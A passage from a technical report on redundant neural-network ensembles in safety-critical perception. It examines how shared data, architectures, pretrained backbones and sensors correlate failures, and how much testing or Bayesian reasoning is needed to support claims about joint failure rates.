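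Suppose a type of sign makes up one in 10,000 of the signs on the road, and the developer collects n random images of signs. The probability that none of them shows this type is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is 37% for 10,000 images. Training more networks on those images doesn't change this probability. To reduce the probability to 1%, the developer needs about 46,000 images.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured error correlations between language models that grade other models' answers. Two graders built from the same base model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed increased the ensemble's effective size, roughly the number of independent members that would be equally useful, by only 0.11. The two graders shared the base model's weights, so networks trained from scratch might differ more.

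### Resampled and separately collected data

In bagging, the developer trains each network on its own random sample from one collection of images. Each sample is as large as the collection but can include the same image several times, so on average it contains about 63% of the distinct images. This makes the networks less likely to share errors caused by a few odd images. Bagging doesn't help if the whole collection lacks a type of sign, or if the labelling team made the same mistake throughout.

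Networks trained on overlapping samples can remain very similar. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, trained networks to outline the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve, in photographs of the eye. They trained on five overlapping subsets of the images, and calculated the effective size of the resulting ensemble of M members as

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two members' failures. This is the earlier formula for the variance of an average, rearranged. The five networks had an effective size of 1.26. Choi and colleagues counted the worst third of all results as failures, so the figure describes ordinary difficult images and may not apply to rare, dangerous errors.

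Developers can also divide the training images among the networks so that no two networks share any. Cohen and colleagues show that if networks trained on separate random samples each fail on a given sign with probability q, then t such networks all fail on it with probability qᵗ. Each part must still be large enough to train a good network. Doran divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits between two identical networks, which reached 99.42% and 99.56% accuracy. Adding their scores gave 99.57%, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images. Doran doesn't report how often both networks were wrong, which would matter more than accuracy for a failure detector.

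Splitting one collection of images in two still leaves both halves with the same gaps. A developer can reduce these shared gaps by sending separate teams to collect images on different roads and in different seasons, and by having each team label its own images. The aviation case discussed later uses two simulators for a similar purpose. Separate collection doesn't help with roads that neither team visited, or with a labelling rule that both teams took from the same faulty specification.

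Labels can also connect datasets that look separate, because developers often have an existing network propose labels for people to correct. Choi and colleagues tested MRSegmentator and TotalSegmentator, two systems that outline organs in medical scans. On 60 CT scans, the correlation between the two systems' scores was 0.976, nearly as high as the 0.988 between two versions of MRSegmentator. The developers of MRSegmentator had used TotalSegmentator to help produce some of their training labels. Both systems also use the same design method, so the labels may not be the main reason for the high correlation. Even so, an assessor should ask which tools helped to label each dataset.

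### Different architectures

A network's architecture, or layout, affects which patterns it learns easily. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers respond to local detail. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches in its first layer. An MLP-Mixer is a simpler design that alternates between calculations within patches and across them.

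In *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (2022), Filipiuk and Singh tested two transformers and two convolutional networks for the chip maker NVIDIA, averaging the outputs of every possible pair. The transformers were more accurate on strongly blurred images, while the convolutional networks were more accurate on images with reduced contrast. Pairs with one network of each kind were on average the most accurate across many kinds of image corruption. On blurred images, replacing one of two transformers with a less accurate convolutional network improved the pair's accuracy.

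All six networks learned from the same images and labels, so the test did not remove those common causes of error. Filipiuk and Singh also counted an output as correct if the right label was among the ten highest-scoring labels. That criterion is reasonable for ImageNet's 1,000 labels, but a network choosing among 12 speed limits would usually meet it by guessing.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch are less optimistic about mixing architectures in *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, the final 2023 version of their study at Intel. They did find that architecture matters more than size for a single network. When they drew lines across the ImageNet test images, the accuracy of ResNet50, a common convolutional network, fell from 75.9% to 35.0%. The accuracy of a transformer of about the same size fell from 81.3% to 55.3%. A convolutional network three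 times as large as the transformer scored only 51.9% on the damaged images.

Mixing architectures was less successful, and in the 364 groups of three described earlier it usually added no resilience. The members' average accuracy predicted the benefit of combining them better than any measure of diversity did.

The two studies used different baselines, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Filipiuk and Singh mainly compared mixed pairs with pairs that shared an architecture, whereas Rosales and colleagues compared each ensemble with its best member. Mixing architectures may therefore help a developer who has already decided to use two networks of similar accuracy, but adding weak networks to a strong one may reduce accuracy.

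Neither study counted identical wrong outputs, but Doran did for a few small networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. The two networks of each type in the table store their numbers at different precisions.

| Pair | Error rates | Same wrong digit | Outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 1.60% and 1.51% | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 1.60% and 0.42% | 0.19% | 1.58% |
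| Two convolutional networks | 0.42% and 0.49% | 0.21% | 0.46% |

The mixed pair agreed on a wrong digit for 19 images in 10,000, whereas it would have done so for fewer than one if the errors had been independent. Two convolutional networks agreed on a wrong digit for 21 images, so mixing architectures barely reduced the number of undetected errors, though it more than tripled the number of images on which the outputs differed.

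Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, found a much larger effect in a driving simulator. They counted an error as shared if both networks missed the same object or reported the same false one. The detector YOLOv8n was wrong in about 19% of cases. It shared errors with YOLOv11n, from the same family, in about 15% of cases, but in only 8% with FCOS, which has a different design.

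The detectors were far less accurate than Doran's digit readers, so a second design had many more errors to catch. The simulator covered only one virtual town, and its artificial images may favour some designs over others. Architecture is worth varying, but neither result justifies assuming a particular reduction in joint failures for a pair of sign readers.

### Training that penalises shared errors

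The techniques so far leave it to chance whether the networks' errors differ. Negative correlation learning instead trains the members together and rewards them for differing from the ensemble's combined output. Training minimises a quantity called the loss, and Rosales and colleagues use this general form of it:

Σᵢ ℓ(hᵢ, y) − (λ/2M) Σᵢ dᵢᵀ D dᵢ

The first sum adds the members' ordinary losses, where hᵢ is the output of member i and y is the correct answer. In the second sum, dᵢ = hᵢ − f is the difference between member i's output and the ensemble's output f. D is the second derivative of the ordinary loss, M is the number of members, and λ sets how strongly training rewards differences.

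For example, suppose two networks estimate the distance to a vehicle 50 metres away, and the ordinary loss is the squared error, for which D is 2. If both estimate 45 metres, the total loss is 25 + 25 = 50. If one estimates 45 and the other 55, their ordinary losses still add up to 50, but each estimate differs from the average by five metres, which reduces the total to 50 − 25λ. Training therefore pushes the networks towards errors that cancel out.

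The value of λ has to stay small. In this example, any value above 2 would reward two correct networks for moving apart without limit. Rosales and colleagues used 0.2 for classifiers on ImageNet and found that the networks failed to learn with larger values.

Their results give little support for rewarding differences directly. They trained ensembles of three ResNet50 networks with several versions of the loss, and those that rewarded different predictions were no more resistant to image corruption. A balanced loss, which combines the ensemble's loss with the average loss of its members, did better:

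λ ℓ(f, y) + ((1 − λ)/M) Σᵢ ℓ(hᵢ, y)

The balanced loss did significantly better than the versions that rewarded different predictions on three of four kinds of corruption. It does not directly reward disagreement, but members can still learn to compensate for each other's errors because that improves the ensemble's output.

Both methods work only with labelled training images. If a faded 30 sign is labelled 80, training pushes the ensemble towards 80, and if the images include no electronic signs, the loss can't encourage the members to behave differently on them. Members trained together also share a training program and can't come from separate teams. For a dependent failure analysis, this adds a common cause that separate training could avoid.

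### Different evidence in the same image

Two networks can give the same answer for different reasons. One might recognise a 60 sign mostly from the 6, and the other from the overall shape of both digits. An attribution method estimates how strongly each pixel influenced an output. Rosales and colleagues measure the diversity of these influences as

A = Σ꜀ Σₚ Var(a꜀,ₚ)

where a꜀,ₚ is the influence of colour channel c at pixel p, and the variance is across the members. They hoped that networks using different evidence would be less likely to fail together.

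Among the 364 ensembles, those with greater attribution diversity tended to gain more from combining their members, while those with greater disagreement in predictions did not. This is only a correlation, and the members' average accuracy was a better guide. Rosales and colleagues also tried subtracting λA from the loss to force the networks to use different pixels, but training was unstable at all five values of λ. The best attempt reached 63.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for an ensemble of separately trained architectures.

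Attribution diversity, which trains the networks to rely on different pixels, could reduce failures caused by a misleading cue, such as a sticker beside the digits. But little on a speed-limit sign besides the digits shows the limit, so a network that must avoid the other network's pixels could rely on the background instead. The networks also still share the same camera, labels and gaps in the training images.

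### Different cameras and sensors

Developers can also give the networks different inputs. Machida's group, the Laboratory for System Dependability at the University of Tsukuba, compares using one model on two inputs with using two models on two inputs. The university reports that the group's mathematical analysis found combining different models with different inputs to be the most stable option. In the analysis, the system fails only when both outputs are wrong, which assumes that the combiner always picks the right output when just one is wrong. The combiner in the sign example can't do that, so the analysis describes the best possible result.

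In the driving simulator, adding a second network reduced shared errors more than adding a second camera. Nagao and Machida mounted another camera 30 centimetres to the side and ran YOLOv8n on both images, which reduced shared errors from 19% to about 16%. Adding a different network, RT-DETR, on the original image reduced them to about 10%. This makes sense, since the two cameras have nearly the same view. A second camera helps if one lens is dirty, but fog affects both cameras.

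Altering the image is a cheaper form of input diversity. Doran took 11 images of the digit 8 that a network had misread and rotated them one degree at a time. The network recognised each one at some angles, and ten of the 11 at about 340 degrees. In operation, however, nobody knows which angle gives the right answer.

Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and lidar, remove more common causes of failure because glare or darkness can affect one far more than the other. They also need separate training data and usually separate pretrained weights. Kirchner and colleagues argue that their design could keep working after losing one sensor if the others provide enough information for the task. A sign reader would probably not meet this condition, since a lidar depth map can show where a sign is but not the number painted on it.

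### Teams, software and hardware

Separate teams may make different choices about data, architecture and training, but only if someone requires or encourages them to. Rosales and colleagues call it a common pitfall to treat independent development as design diversity. They describe a safety-critical project whose designers let several teams collaborate to find problems in the specification. The collaboration may well have helped with those problems, but it sacrificed the independence that separate teams were meant to provide. Two teams that follow the same popular recipe for image classifiers could also produce similar networks without talking to each other.

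The software framework, the library a developer uses to train and run networks, can also introduce faults. If both sign readers use a library that resizes images incorrectly, both learn from distorted digits. Using a different framework for each network reduces this risk, unless the developer prepares the images for both with the same program.

Separate processors protect against hardware faults but not against errors in what the networks have learned. Filipiuk and Singh give the example of lockstep execution, in which different hardware engines run the same calculation in parallel so that comparing the results can reveal a fault. When Doran presented the same image to one network 10,000 times, the output never changed, so a copy of a network running without hardware faults would repeat all the original's mistakes.

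The table shows what each technique does when a developer changes nothing else. "Reduces" means the common cause can remain, for instance because two separate datasets lack the same type of sign.

| Technique | Luck of one training run | Gaps in the images | Label errors | Pretrained weights | Sensor | Training software | Processor faults | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
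| Bagging | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces isolated errors | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Separately collected and labelled data | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Different architectures | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Negative correlation learning | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves, and adds joint training | Leaves | Leaves |
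| Attribution diversity | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves, and adds joint training | Leaves | Leaves |
| Different sensors | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Different teams | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
| Different frameworks | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
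| Separate hardware | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves |

None of the techniques corrects a faulty specification, such as one that omits electronic signs.

### Shared pretrained weights

Many developers now build a vision network from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, instead of training one from scratch. They reuse most of the foundation model as a "backbone", and either freeze it and train a small output stage (the head) or adjust all the weights on their own images (fine-tuning). Two ensemble members built on the same backbone share nearly everything they have learned about images.

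Separate heads add very little diversity. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that heads on a frozen backbone share the same internal representation, labels and training objective, so they tend to make similar decisions even if their weights differ.

Choi and colleagues trained several heads on each of 17 frozen backbones and compared how well each network did on the same images. They did this for five medical tasks, including outlining polyps, a heart chamber and brain tumours. Depending on the task, the average correlation between scores was 0.96 to 0.99 for heads on the same backbone, 0.40 to 0.75 for different backbones from the same family, and 0.19 to 0.65 for backbones from different families.

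Shared backbones seem to add to the effect of difficult images. When Choi and colleagues used other networks' scores to adjust for each image's difficulty, the difference between shared and separate backbones grew.

Using different backbones helped, but four of them gave much less benefit than four independent networks. In a smaller set of 11 backbones, the average effective size of a four-backbone ensemble ranged from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc. Even with the best backbone from each of four families, the effective size was below two in 910 of 1,400 trials.

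Fine-tuning can make the members more alike, even though each backbone changes in its own way. For the optic cup, the correlation between different backbones rose from 0.31 to as much as 0.66 after fine-tuning, and the effective size of four members fell from 2.42 to between 1.65 and 1.75. For polyps it hardly changed. Fine-tuning all the networks on the same images and labels probably made them more alike. A developer who replaces a shared backbone but keeps a shared dataset may therefore gain less than expected.

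Networks without pretrained weights can still fail together. Choi and colleagues trained two architectures from scratch on two of the tasks, and pairs with the same architecture were again more correlated than mixed pairs. Avoiding foundation models is therefore not enough to support claim 5, and it may also reduce accuracy.

### Whether stronger models make more similar errors

If better networks make more similar errors, improving each member of an ensemble could make comparing their outputs less effective at detecting errors. The clearest evidence that they do comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, were similar in size, or were both more accurate.

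*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a strong link between capability and similarity, after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so little of the trend can be explained by strong models failing only on the hardest questions, which are hard for all of them. The paper also suggests that changing to a very different architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

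Models that process images show at least part of this pattern. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The average error correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and all 17 models together were equivalent to about 2.86 independent voters. Using models from different companies would therefore reduce the correlation, but most of it would remain.

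A sign reader is a much narrower system than a vision-language model. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that correlated errors were more widespread among language models than among image classifiers, so these figures may exaggerate the problem for sign readers. They still show that a developer can't assume joint failures will fall in proportion when both networks improve. If each network's error rate halves but most of the corrected errors were ones the other network didn't make, the pair passes on almost as many wrong readings as before.

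Errors in the test labels can also make strong networks look more alike than they are. Suppose 20 signs in a test of 10,000 have the wrong label and two networks read all 20 correctly. The test would count these as 20 joint failures with identical outputs. People should therefore check the original image for every joint failure, which is practical because there are usually few.

### Whether forcing diversity helps

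Researchers disagree about whether to force strong networks to differ or to make each one as accurate as possible. Supporters of forcing them argue that ordinary training gives every member the same goal. *Breaking Diversity Collapse* proposes a training objective that encourages agreement on familiar, clean images and disagreement elsewhere. This is attractive for a failure detector because the members would then disagree mainly on images unlike those they learned from. For example, they would read an unfamiliar sign differently instead of all making the same mistake.

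The argument against a general reward for disagreement is that strong networks are right about most images, so the reward mostly disturbs correct answers. If two networks each misread 1% of signs, training them to disagree on a random sign will nearly always affect a sign that both read correctly. The failed training runs at Intel fit this explanation, as does the finding that members' accuracy was the best predictor of an ensemble's benefit. Choi and colleagues also cite 2024 research by Abe and colleagues, which found that encouraging diversity can reduce the benefit of an ensemble of deep classifiers.

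For an ensemble that only has to be accurate on average, the evidence favours strong members and, at most, a balanced loss. A developer who wants a failure detector needs a different measure of success. Suppose a penalty raises each sign reader's errors from 100 to 150 in 10,000 but reduces the pair's identical wrong outputs from 30 to 10. The networks' average accuracy would fall, but the pair would pass on only a third as many wrong readings. It would also withhold more readings. The original pair withholds 130, made up of 120 signs that only one network misreads and 10 that both misread in different ways. The new pair would withhold 280 if its 10 identical wrong outputs were its only joint failures.

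The Intel and NVIDIA experiments don't show whether such a trade is possible, because they measured accuracy and general diversity. Doran's small test suggests that changing the architecture may help very little when the better network is already accurate, while Nagao and Machida's results suggest that weaker detectors can gain more. A developer who wants to force diversity should therefore compare the diverse pair with two ordinary networks of the same cost and count identical wrong outputs for both pairs.

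### Finding out which shared item matters

A dependent failure analysis lists shared items, but it doesn't show which causes the most joint failures. Developers can investigate this by changing one item at a time, much as Choi and colleagues compared networks with shared and separate backbones.

For the sign readers, a developer could collect two datasets, choose two backbones and train a network for each of the four combinations. This gives six pairs to compare on the same test signs:

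- Two pairs share a dataset but not a backbone.
- Two pairs share a backbone but not a dataset.
- Two pairs share neither.

If pairs of networks that share a dataset produce 30 identical wrong outputs, pairs that share a backbone produce 13, and pairs that share neither produce 12, then separate datasets are probably worth their cost, but replacing the backbone gains little. The developer should repeat the training with several seeds, because differences this small could be due to chance.

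The results would provide measured evidence for claim 5 on the items that the developer varied. All four networks would still use the same camera and follow the same specification, so the experiment couldn't show how many of the remaining 12 errors the camera and specification cause.

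## How much testing a claim about joint failure needs

A developer can use a difference between 12 and 30 shared errors to identify which common cause to remove, but a safety claim needs an upper limit on how often both networks will be wrong on new inputs. A short calculation gives the number of test inputs needed to support that limit, and most attempts to use fewer rely on an assumption about independence.

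### Tests without a joint failure

Suppose a pair of networks fails jointly with probability p on each input, and the developer tests it on n independent inputs. The probability of seeing no joint failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Claiming 95% confidence means that a pair with a joint failure rate of p or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time, so

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

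To show that joint failures are rarer than one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million test inputs without a joint failure. The top claim for the two sign readers is that at most one wrong reading in 10,000 is passed on. Supporting it takes about 30,000 signs on which the two readers never give the same wrong output.

A good pair can fail this test through bad luck. A pair whose true joint failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of finishing without a failure, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has only a 74% chance. If one joint failure occurs, the number of inputs needed rises to about 4.7/p, and if two occur, it rises to 6.3/p. A developer who wants to claim a joint failure rate below one in a million should therefore plan for more than 3 million inputs.

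Every input also needs a correct label. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that labelling one road image costs at least €0.775. At that price, 3 million labels cost about €2.3 million, which a car maker could afford.

### Why multiplying error rates saves nothing

If two networks each fail on one input in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both fail on one in a million, so about 3,000 failure-free inputs per network would seem to be enough. Because both test results have to be right at once, Gottschalk and colleagues split the allowed 5% chance of error between the networks, which raises the number to about 3,700 each. Even with separate test sets, the total is 7,400 inputs instead of 3 million.

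But the developer also has to show that the errors are independent. Let s be the share of network A's failures that network B shares. The joint failure rate is A's failure rate multiplied by s, and under independence s equals B's ordinary failure rate, one in 1,000. To show that s is this small, the developer can apply the same rule to A's failures alone, which means collecting 3,000 failures of A and finding that B shares none of them. A fails once in 1,000 inputs, so this takes 3 million inputs. In general, if A's failure rate is p, the developer needs

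(3/s)/p = 3/(s × p)

inputs. Since s × p is the joint failure rate, this is the direct test again.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the correlation ρ between the errors. For rare failures, the joint failure rate is roughly ρp + p², so ρ has to be about as small as p to keep the joint rate near p². Even if the true correlation is zero, confirming that it is below 0.001 takes about 2.7 million inputs.

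The smaller test would probably miss a serious violation of independence. If both networks pass 3,000 inputs without a failure, the correlation between their failures can't be calculated. If B fails on a tenth of the inputs where A fails, the joint failure rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times the claimed rate, but a test on 3,000 inputs would still show no joint failure 74% of the time. Without an assumption about how the networks' failures are related, the test supports only a joint failure rate of at most one in 1,000, because the two networks can't fail together more often than either fails.

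Werling and other BMW engineers give an example of how much testing the independence assumption appears to save. They imagine 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which one sensor misses no pedestrians, a second misses one and a third misses two. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Assuming independence, they estimate that this vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. They calculate that reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100 times as much data.

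The same 1,000 encounters, treated as a test of the vote itself, support an estimated failure rate of only about one in 1,000, and only if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian. One such shared miss would double the estimate. Nearly all of the hundredfold reduction in testing therefore comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues call this a first analysis and later split the data by known common causes, but they concede that rare failures make it hard to estimate how strongly the sensors depend on each other.

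A developer can more safely reduce the time it takes to encounter difficult inputs. BMW's scenario of a partly blocked lane occurs once in 50 hours of driving, so 1,000 natural encounters would take 50,000 hours. The engineers instead re-enact it 1,000 times on a test track, drawing speeds and positions at random from a model based on data from customers' cars. This reduces the driving but not the number of encounters needed, so directly testing their target of one missed reaction in two million encounters would still take 6 million re-enactments.

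### Why video frames are not independent inputs

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3 million frames in 28 hours, but the calculation assumes independent inputs, and successive frames show almost the same scene. If a sign appears in 40 frames and the correlation between errors on any two of them is 0.9, the earlier formula for effective size gives 40/(1 + 39 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent inputs.

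Gottschalk and colleagues assume that images taken less than a metre apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres. At ten-metre intervals, 3 million images cover 30,000 kilometres. They call this spacing an ad hoc assumption, and it is probably too short for joint failures, because low sun or a dirty lens can affect both networks for many kilometres. For a sign reader, it is safer to count each sign as one independent input, though in a snowstorm even neighbouring signs may count as less than one each.

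*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews why software failures tend to cluster. A sequence of inputs can enter a region where the software fails and stay there for some time. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions can become steadily more difficult. The paper's model therefore has two unknowns: the probability that a run of the software fails, and the probability that it fails if the previous run did.

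As a result, a test without failures can give less confidence than a test with a few. This is probably because a perfect record also fits a system whose failures come in rare but long bursts, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that there are no such bursts. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao also identify conditions under which assuming independence is harmless, because an assessor who doubts it reaches the same result as one who uses ordinary Bayesian analysis. A developer has to justify assuming those conditions, so test reports should show how the joint failures were spread over signs, drives and days.

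### What redundancy saves in automated driving

Claims about fatal accidents need far more testing. Gottschalk and colleagues start from the 2019 death rate on German roads, about one per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable scenario, automated cars must be ten times safer than that, and perception errors are allowed to cause half of the remaining risk. With one image every ten metres, a direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

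They then calculate how far redundant networks would reduce this number if the system failed only when all of its networks did:

| Networks | Images needed in the most favourable scenario |
|---|---|
| One | 1.5 trillion |
| Two, independent errors | 52 million |
| Two, correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three, independent errors | 1.5 million |
| Three, correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion |

A correlation of only 0.01 between the failures of two networks increases the testing needed about 700 times. The figures for independent networks also depend on the unit used for failure rates. Gottschalk and colleagues multiply rates per kilometre, but multiplying rates per image would reduce the 52 million to about 5 million for the same networks.

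To measure how correlated the errors of real networks are, researchers trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). They varied the training images, the architecture and the method of setting the starting weights, and repeated each of the eight combinations ten times. When both networks trained on the same images, the error correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. When they trained on separate images, it fell to 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Statistical tests rejected independence in every case.

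The lower correlations did not reduce joint failures, because the networks with separate images were also less accurate. Based on the published averages, two networks were both wrong on about 6.5% of letters whether they shared everything or nothing. On the photographs, the joint failure rate rose from about 22% with everything shared to 26% with nothing shared.

Gottschalk and colleagues also checked whether errors become independent among images of similar difficulty, as some of the difficulty models assume. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks' scores were. In the most uncertain group, the errors of networks that shared nothing had correlations of 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs, still too high for independence. In the most confident groups, the correlation was close to 1, so an error by one network was nearly always an error by both. Some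 of these images may have been mislabeled, but the pattern is worrying if a combiner relies on agreement between two confident networks.

A training penalty on shared errors could lower the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but at the highest setting it reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, raising the combined output's accuracy by almost one percentage point while the correlation stayed around 0.5.

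Giving the networks different inputs had the largest effect on correlation. With ordinary training, five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.24. Training with a strong penalty gave the lowest average, 0.15, but ruined several of the networks. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that correlations like those they measured would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

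The networks were small, with error rates of roughly 10% to 30%, and the "sensors" were different views of the same digit. Their correlations may not hold for a camera and a radar that each fail very rarely. But a developer who expects a correlation of 0.001 from better networks has to measure it, which takes as much data as the direct test.

### Starting from a limited belief

Bayesian analysis can also reduce the testing needed by combining test results with what an assessor already has reason to believe. The assessor describes this belief as a prior, a distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. Zhao and colleagues point out that few assessors can justify a complete prior. They warn that a convenient choice, such as treating all failure rates as equally likely, adds assumptions that can make the result dangerously optimistic.

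Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who might say only, "I am 80% confident that the joint failure rate is at most one in 100,000." The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε and wants to establish a less demanding limit b. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if the belief is right and only just above b if it is wrong, because such a small excess is the hardest to detect. After n independent inputs without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

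θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the two sign readers, let ε be one identical wrong output in 100,000 signs and b one in 10,000. The formula then gives the number of signs for 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence in at most 1 in 100,000 | Signs without an identical wrong output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The ordinary test takes 30,000 signs, so prior belief helps only if it is already strong. An assessor who starts out 90% confident already believes that the pair is probably ten times better than it needs to be, and the safety case has to justify that confidence. Salako and Zhao find that when tests may be correlated, an assessor who starts with too little confidence can't gain from testing, because even good results eventually reduce confidence.

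Dong and colleagues suggest a possible source for some of the belief. Their method estimates a classifier's failure rate from how often different inputs occur in use and how well the classifier withstands small changes to them. The method assesses only one classifier, so for a pair the developer would need a similar estimate of how often both networks are wrong on the same input.

An assessor can apply the method to the pair as a single system and count its joint failures, but can't use it to derive a low joint failure rate from separate beliefs about each network. If the assessor is 90% confident that each network fails at most once in 1,000 inputs, the two could still, in the worst case, always fail on the same inputs, so the assessor can't claim any credit for the second network. Zhao and colleagues accordingly describe dividing a reliability target between two channels as an open challenge.

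*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to a measure closer to operational use, the probability that a system will handle its next m inputs without a failure. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and assigns a probability to each. The method then calculates the lowest probability of failure-free operation consistent with those assigned probabilities and with the successes and failures so far.

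The boundaries of the ranges limit what testing can achieve. If the lowest range runs from zero to one failure in 100,000, even endless testing without failures can't raise the guaranteed chance of handling the next 10,000 inputs without a failure above about 90%. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another. A developer therefore has to repeat the analysis when the claim changes.

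They add that small departures from independence between tests can have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues had earlier reported a belief that the effect was negligible when failures are absent or rare, but they called for more study. The later work gives assessors good reason not to rely on that belief.

### Statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage process for issuing a formal certificate based on statistical testing. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and specifies which disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or scratches on the lens. The developer or an outside body then tests whether the system meets the limit, which does not require access to the network's weights.

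In the second stage, the tester picks images that the network classifies correctly and creates many disturbed copies of each. The network's highest score for a wrong label varies between copies. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can estimate how often the score would be high enough to cause an error. The tester averages the results over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on the error of an average, to add a safety margin.

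Setting the acceptable risk separately from measuring the actual risk is useful because it stops a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the results. The measurement is much weaker evidence for a pair of networks. It starts from correctly classified images, so it misses a snowy sign that the network misreads without any added disturbance. It also assesses only one network, and with two separate certificates the developer would again have to assume that the two networks fail independently.

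Hoeffding's inequality is also a poor tool for rare failures, because the number of samples it requires grows with the square of the precision. Showing that a joint failure rate is below one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 trillion samples with the inequality, compared with 3 million with the failure-free test. Levy and Perl propose a limit of one failure in a billion hours for an emergency braking system. If the limit were instead one failure in a billion images, the inequality would require more than two billion billion images at 99% confidence.

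The estimates are also too imprecise for such limits. In a comparison that Levy and Perl cite, the method estimated that a language model withstood spelling errors 94.44% of the time, when the true figure was 94.61%. That is a good estimate of an ordinary error rate, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and list certification of a deployed system among the next steps.

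The certificate applies to one version of a system. Levy and Perl require new samples whenever a developer makes a material update or changes the conditions of use. Zhao and colleagues' method similarly assumes a fixed network in an unchanging environment.

### What retraining does to the evidence

Claim 6 in the safety case, that the other claims stay true after retraining, is difficult to support because a more accurate network can make new mistakes. In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues tested a classifier of computer traffic that had been retrained on twice as much data. Retraining fixed about 3,000 errors but introduced 784 new ones. The retrained classifier was 99% accurate, but nearly half of its roughly 1,700 errors were new.

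In the pair of sign readers tested on 100,000 signs, network A misreads 1,000 signs before retraining, and B also misreads 300 of these. If retraining changes A's errors in the proportions just described, A then misreads about 435 signs, of which 235 are old errors and 200 are new. The pair's joint failures rise from 300 to about 435 if B also misreads all of these signs, and fall to zero on this test if B reads them all correctly. A's accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to work out how often the pair fails jointly.

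Bloomfield and colleagues raise the same concern about a camera network paired with lidar. The network may have been compensating for a weakness of the lidar, and retraining the network could remove that protection. They did not study whether this happens, and they know of no theory that guarantees the benefits of retraining will outweigh the new faults it introduces.

Salako and Zhao describe Bayesian methods that transfer confidence from an old system to its replacement, provided the evidence suggests that the replacement is no worse. For an ensemble, this means that the replacement's members fail together no more often than the old members did. A rise in one member's accuracy doesn't establish that, so it isn't enough to justify carrying old evidence forward.

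### Re-testing, change control and monitoring

Re-testing can restore most of the evidence with reasonable effort if the developer keeps the old inputs and labels. BMW's engineers record the sensor data from their track experiments so that they can run every new software version on the same recordings. Recordings are also more dependable than repeated simulations. Bloomfield and colleagues found that timing in their simulator varied from run to run, so a result could change for reasons unrelated to the new software. However, recordings become much less useful when the camera is replaced with a new one.

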